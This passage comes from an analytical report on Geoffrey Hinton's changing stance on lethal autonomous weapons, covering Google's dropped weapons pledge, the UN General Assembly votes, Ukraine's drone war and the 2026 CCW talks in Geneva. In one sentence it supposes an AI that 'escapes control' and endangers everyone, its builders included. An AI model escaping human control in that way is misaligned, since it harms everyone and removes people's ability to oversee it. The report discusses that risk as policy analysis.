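In February 2025 Google, Hinton's former employer, dropped its promise not to develop weapons. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Google made the promise in 2018, amid an outcry over its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and did not renew the contract. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) report in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that the company removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons, from its principles page. Google justified the change in a blog post by saying that "democracies should lead in AI development", a version of the argument about rivals.

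Hinton told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that Google's decision to drop its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance showed its principles "were up for sale", but he gave no evidence that money had decided the matter. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* also describes him as particularly disappointed with the company. The timing suggests that politics may have played a part. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the new principles appeared weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. Other AI researchers welcomed the decision. *Andrew Ng backs Google's military pivot* (Greenwood, 2025) quotes Ng, the founder of the Google Brain research team, as "very glad that Google has changed its stance".

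When Demis Hassabis, who signed the 2015 letter, joined Google, he obtained a pledge that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. By 2025, however, Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Hinton complained to RNZ that even Europe's AI rules, among the strictest in the world, exempt military uses.

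### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in each of these three years.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

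The totals for the first two years come from the UN General Assembly's voting records, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Some accounts give different figures because they use the votes of the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes on each draft some weeks earlier. The committee approved the 2023 draft by 164 votes to 5, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the 2025 draft by 156 to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

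The General Assembly's resolutions ban nothing and create no legal duties for states. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. Human Rights Watch (2024) urged the countries that had voted in favour to start negotiating a treaty, but the 2024 resolution led only to informal consultations the following year. In 2025, the Assembly asked the CCW's members to work towards completing the draft elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) lists "lowering the threshold for" conflicts among the dangers, which is close to Hinton's worry about invasions. It also acknowledges that new technology could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

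The number of supporters hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but some important governments changed their votes. The United States voted for the first resolution, as Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) reports, but against the third. Israel went from abstaining to opposing. India moved in the other direction. It voted against in 2023, abstained in 2024, and neither opposed nor abstained in 2025.

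The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, all close to Russia or at war with it, among the 2024 abstentions. Of the six, only Poland abstained again a year later, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

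China abstained in both 2024 and 2025. A treaty among the 164 states that voted in favour in 2025 would therefore include Britain but none of the other four countries that Hinton had named as developing these weapons. Those four all belong to the CCW, where any one of them can block a text.

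## 2026: the war in Ukraine, Hinton's change of view and the Geneva talks

Hinton had backed a ban for more than twelve years when he told NBC News in late May 2026 that he was no longer so sure. The network published the interview on 9 June. According to Business Insider's *'Godfather of AI' Says War in Ukraine Changed His View* (2026), he had once thought people should "try very hard to prevent lethal autonomous weapons", but the war in Ukraine had made the question "much more complicated".

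His reason was self-defence. "Ukraine is surviving because of drones," he said, and if that is what modern war is about, "it's very hard to argue that one country should refuse to do it". He was still uneasy about AI in war, which he called "a mess". He added that only public pressure would restrain the big AI companies. He saw his job as explaining AI's dangers and benefits to the public.

### How far he moved

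Hinton's remark about one country refusing concerns a country that gives up lethal autonomous weapons alone. He had signed letters asking all countries to give them up together, and in July 2025 his "one hope" was still that each government would do so if the others did. These positions are consistent, and he did not reject a treaty or say that anyone should build the weapons.

But he did say he used to think it was right to try very hard to prevent these weapons, which is what the campaign for a treaty does. He seems to have lost his certainty without settling on another position.

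News reports made the change sound larger. Business Insider wrote that the war had made Hinton more receptive to military uses of AI, TechBriefly (2026) called him "more open" to them, and Jucan (2026) reported on the Romanian news site HotNews that the war had changed his mind about them. These summaries are defensible, but "military uses of AI" covers far more than the weapons Hinton was talking about. Armies also use AI to translate radio traffic and schedule repairs, and he signed no letter objecting to those uses.

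*Geoffrey Hinton changes stance on military AI due to Ukraine war*, a machine-made summary on the site Feedbagel, is unreliable. It carries the byline of Natalie Musumeci, a Business Insider reporter, and includes three "key quotes" from Hinton. None of the three is in the Business Insider article that the software was condensing, so the software very probably made them up. In the bluntest, Hinton recalls thinking that AI should never be used in warfare and adds, "but now I think we have to". That would be an endorsement, whereas Hinton had only said how hard it was to tell a country in Ukraine's position to refuse.

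He does not appear to have returned to the subject in the second half of the year, and his November interviews were about other dangers. According to InternetUA's *«На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль»* (2026), he told The Guardian that AI could cause its own Chernobyl by the end of 2027, perhaps through a cyberattack that stops power stations or shuts down the financial sector for a week. He thought such a disaster might be enough to make people pay attention. He had similarly expected rules on battle robots to follow only after something very nasty had happened.

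In the same month, Hinton talked to Channel 4 News about Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Kennedy (2026) writes in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* that Hinton was not convinced by the argument that Anthropic should press on in case China gets there first. That is awkward given his remarks on Ukraine, because his argument there also starts from what a rival will do. He could answer that Ukraine is already under attack, and that a working drone protects the country that owns it, whereas an AI that escapes control endangers everyone, including its builders.

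### What the war shows about autonomy

Hinton moves from drones to lethal autonomous weapons, but most of Ukraine's drones are not autonomous weapons. Business Insider reports that people largely pilot and direct them. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explains that engineers add AI to the small drones that pilots fly by camera by attaching a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip. The module's two main functions are navigating without help and guiding the drone over the "last mile", which is known as terminal guidance. The ban that campaigners usually propose would allow both functions.

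Ukrainian forces have a practical reason to keep people in charge. An analyst interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes human control as a safety measure, because recognition software has mistaken a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian. Both sides use similar vehicles and equipment, so such mistakes are a serious military problem as well as a moral one.

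Drones in general may also deserve less credit than Hinton gave them. An analyst at RUSI, a London defence institute, says in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* that Russian pressure on Ukrainian positions has become intermittent. The analyst attributes this partly to better use of drones, but much more to Ukraine's improved coordination of drones with infantry and artillery.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine*, a speaker named Dumbacher takes the opposite view, saying Ukraine has prevented a full Russian takeover "in large part because of autonomous weapons". Just before this, the discussion covers an operation in which Ukrainian agents smuggled drones into Russia and, by Ukraine's count, disabled around 40 strategic bombers. Ukraine has said that pilots flew those drones remotely, with software to help if the signal failed. The raid is therefore weak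 evidence that a defender needs machines that choose their own targets, though it is good evidence that cheap drones can hurt a great power.

Hinton's argument is more persuasive as a forecast. Terminal guidance helps against jamming but does not reduce the number of pilots an army needs, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, expects the race to matter a great deal. A pilot can't steer hundreds of drones at once, so a large swarm needs software to make at least some of the decisions.

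A ban on military robots that both sides obeyed would hurt a defender that is more heavily outnumbered in people than in drone production. Suppose Ukraine has 2,000 drone pilots and Russia has 3,000, and each pilot can make one attack a day. Under the ban, Russia makes three attacks for every two of Ukraine's. Without it, drones don't need pilots, so the number of drones sets the limit. If each country can build 6,000 a day, they can make equal numbers of attacks, and Ukraine is better off without the ban. If Russia can build 12,000 and Ukraine only 6,000, Russia makes two attacks for every one of Ukraine's, and Ukraine is better off with the ban. Ukraine may well be more outnumbered in people than in drone production now, but it can't count on that continuing, since Russia has the larger economy.

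Russia also makes heavy use of existing drones. It launches 950 a day into Kherson, and Ukraine intercepts 90 per cent of them, according to Channel 4 News' *How drones and AI are turning the tide in Ukraine war*. About 95 a day still reach the city, where many of the remaining residents are old.

### Reports of autonomous attacks

There is much less evidence about drones that choose their own targets. In June 2026 New Scientist reported a test with fully autonomous drones. A test shows that somebody can build such a weapon, but it provides little evidence of how well the weapon would work across a whole front or how much Ukraine would lose without it.

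In *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert describes something closer to regular use. He writes that Ukraine reportedly used autonomous Hornet drones in June against many targets around Mariupol, on the supply routes between Russia and Crimea. The drones were programmed to "lock on to targets" and strike without human intervention. It is unclear from this wording whether an operator had marked each target first, in which case this was only terminal guidance.

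In the gravest reported case, a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians on 6 July 2026, according to The New York Times. Outsiders may never learn for certain whether software chose the target. If it did, Hinton was roughly right when he predicted in March 2023 that Putin would use autonomous weapons as soon as he had them. The case is also a reason not to treat autonomy mainly as a defender's tool.

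Critics and defenders of these weapons draw opposite lessons from the war. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) is an interview with Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who helped found ICRAC. In its introduction, the magazine complains that people debate AI doomsdays while armies already use AI to direct weapons "with minimal human oversight". On this view, the war makes rules more urgent because the weapons become more normal with every month of use.

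Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, wants machines to do as much of the fighting as possible and, someday, to make some of the decisions to kill. "The world needs security, and only autonomous weapons can ensure it," he says in The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots*. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, argues more mildly that Ukraine's drones could deter aggressors, because even a belligerent country will hesitate to attack a small one that can hit back hard. Hinton's older fear was the reverse, that robots would make invasions easier. The same article quotes Bonnie Docherty of Harvard, who expects autonomous weapons to spread to policing and border control, where deterring an invader is no justification.

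Fedorov's claim is too strong, because piloted drones have also given Ukraine security, and an autonomous weapon that protects Ukraine can threaten it once Russia has a copy. But he is right that a government fighting for survival will not wait for a treaty before using weapons that work, and Hinton seems to have accepted this in May.

### The expert group's text

Meanwhile the CCW's expert group was finishing three years of work on possible rules. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025) gives the group's mandate as formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element is a draft provision, such as a definition or a prohibition. The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration that creates no legal duties. Governments that opposed a treaty could therefore help draft the instrument without accepting that it would be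 binding.

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group and kept revising a single draft, the "rolling text". The version of 18 December 2025 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). The group had agreed on this wording only provisionally, and no part of the text would be final until all of it was agreed.

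That definition matters for Hinton's argument because drones with terminal guidance would fall outside the rules, so Ukraine could accept the rules and keep most of the drones it relies on. The word "can" is more of a problem because it describes what a weapon is able to do, regardless of how its crew uses it. A drone with an autonomous mode might count as an autonomous weapon even if a pilot flew it on every mission.

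In September 2026 the group adopted its final report, including a set of elements, by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. No delegation objected, but none signed the report, and it did not commit them to anything. The article on Petraeus wrongly lists Britain, the United States, Russia and China among the "signatories".

Many governments wanted to go further. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate based on the rolling text. A year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Not all of them had endorsed a binding treaty; governments can also negotiate a document with no legal force.

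### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Days earlier, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". On 18 November the ICRC urged governments to act at once to preserve meaningful human control.

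Halfway through the week, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Science Diplomat described these states more cautiously, as ones that supported or were open to a binding protocol, and being open to a protocol is a weaker position than demanding one. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its 128 members. That would be an overwhelming majority if the CCW made decisions by vote.

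The CCW does not vote on such decisions, so there is no count of opponents as there is for General Assembly resolutions. Russia, the United States, Israel and India had all argued against new binding rules in earlier rounds of the talks, and all but India had voted against the General Assembly's resolution in December 2025. American policy was also moving away from limits. Business Insider reports that President Trump signed a directive in early June 2026 to speed up the use of AI for national security. By then the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for asking that its AI not be used on autonomous weapons, by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Google had dropped its own promise on weapons in 2025.

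On 20 November, the last day of the conference, delegates adopted a new mandate but could not agree to start negotiating a protocol. The expert group will keep drafting the rules until 2028 and will also recommend whether they should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

Some of the disagreement in the coverage may be due to timing. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) appeared on the afternoon of 20 November and still described the mandate as unresolved. The rest is due to emphasis. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. This was a defeat for the states that had come seeking one, and it meant governments would miss the 2026 deadline that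 Guterres and Spoljaric had set three years earlier.

The new mandate still goes further than the old one, since the group now has to draft an instrument rather than produce elements of one. It also has to address whether the instrument should be legally binding, which it was previously instructed not to prejudge. But if the group continues to work by consensus, a single government can stop it from recommending a binding treaty. Unless Russia and the United States change their positions, the likeliest results in 2028 are a document without legal force or another extension.

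Ukraine's position is somewhere between the campaigners' and Russia's. It abstained on the General Assembly's resolution in 2024 but not in 2025, and it has not voted against any of the three resolutions. It has set few limits at home. The analyst who spoke to GZERO Media describes a non-binding white paper in which the government promises to comply with international law but also not to restrict military AI. In practice, the analyst says, Ukraine will not stop anyone from developing autonomous weapons.

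Recent experience with landmines gives Ukraine and its neighbours a reason to be wary of a treaty that Russia doesn't join. In 2025 the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty, which Russia had never joined, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations. In 2017 Hinton and his co-authors had cited that treaty as the model for a ban on autonomous weapons, because willing states could conclude it without waiting for the rest. If willing states banned autonomous weapons in the same way and Ukraine joined, it would have to give up weapons that Russia could keep. Hinton found that situation hard to defend in his NBC interview.
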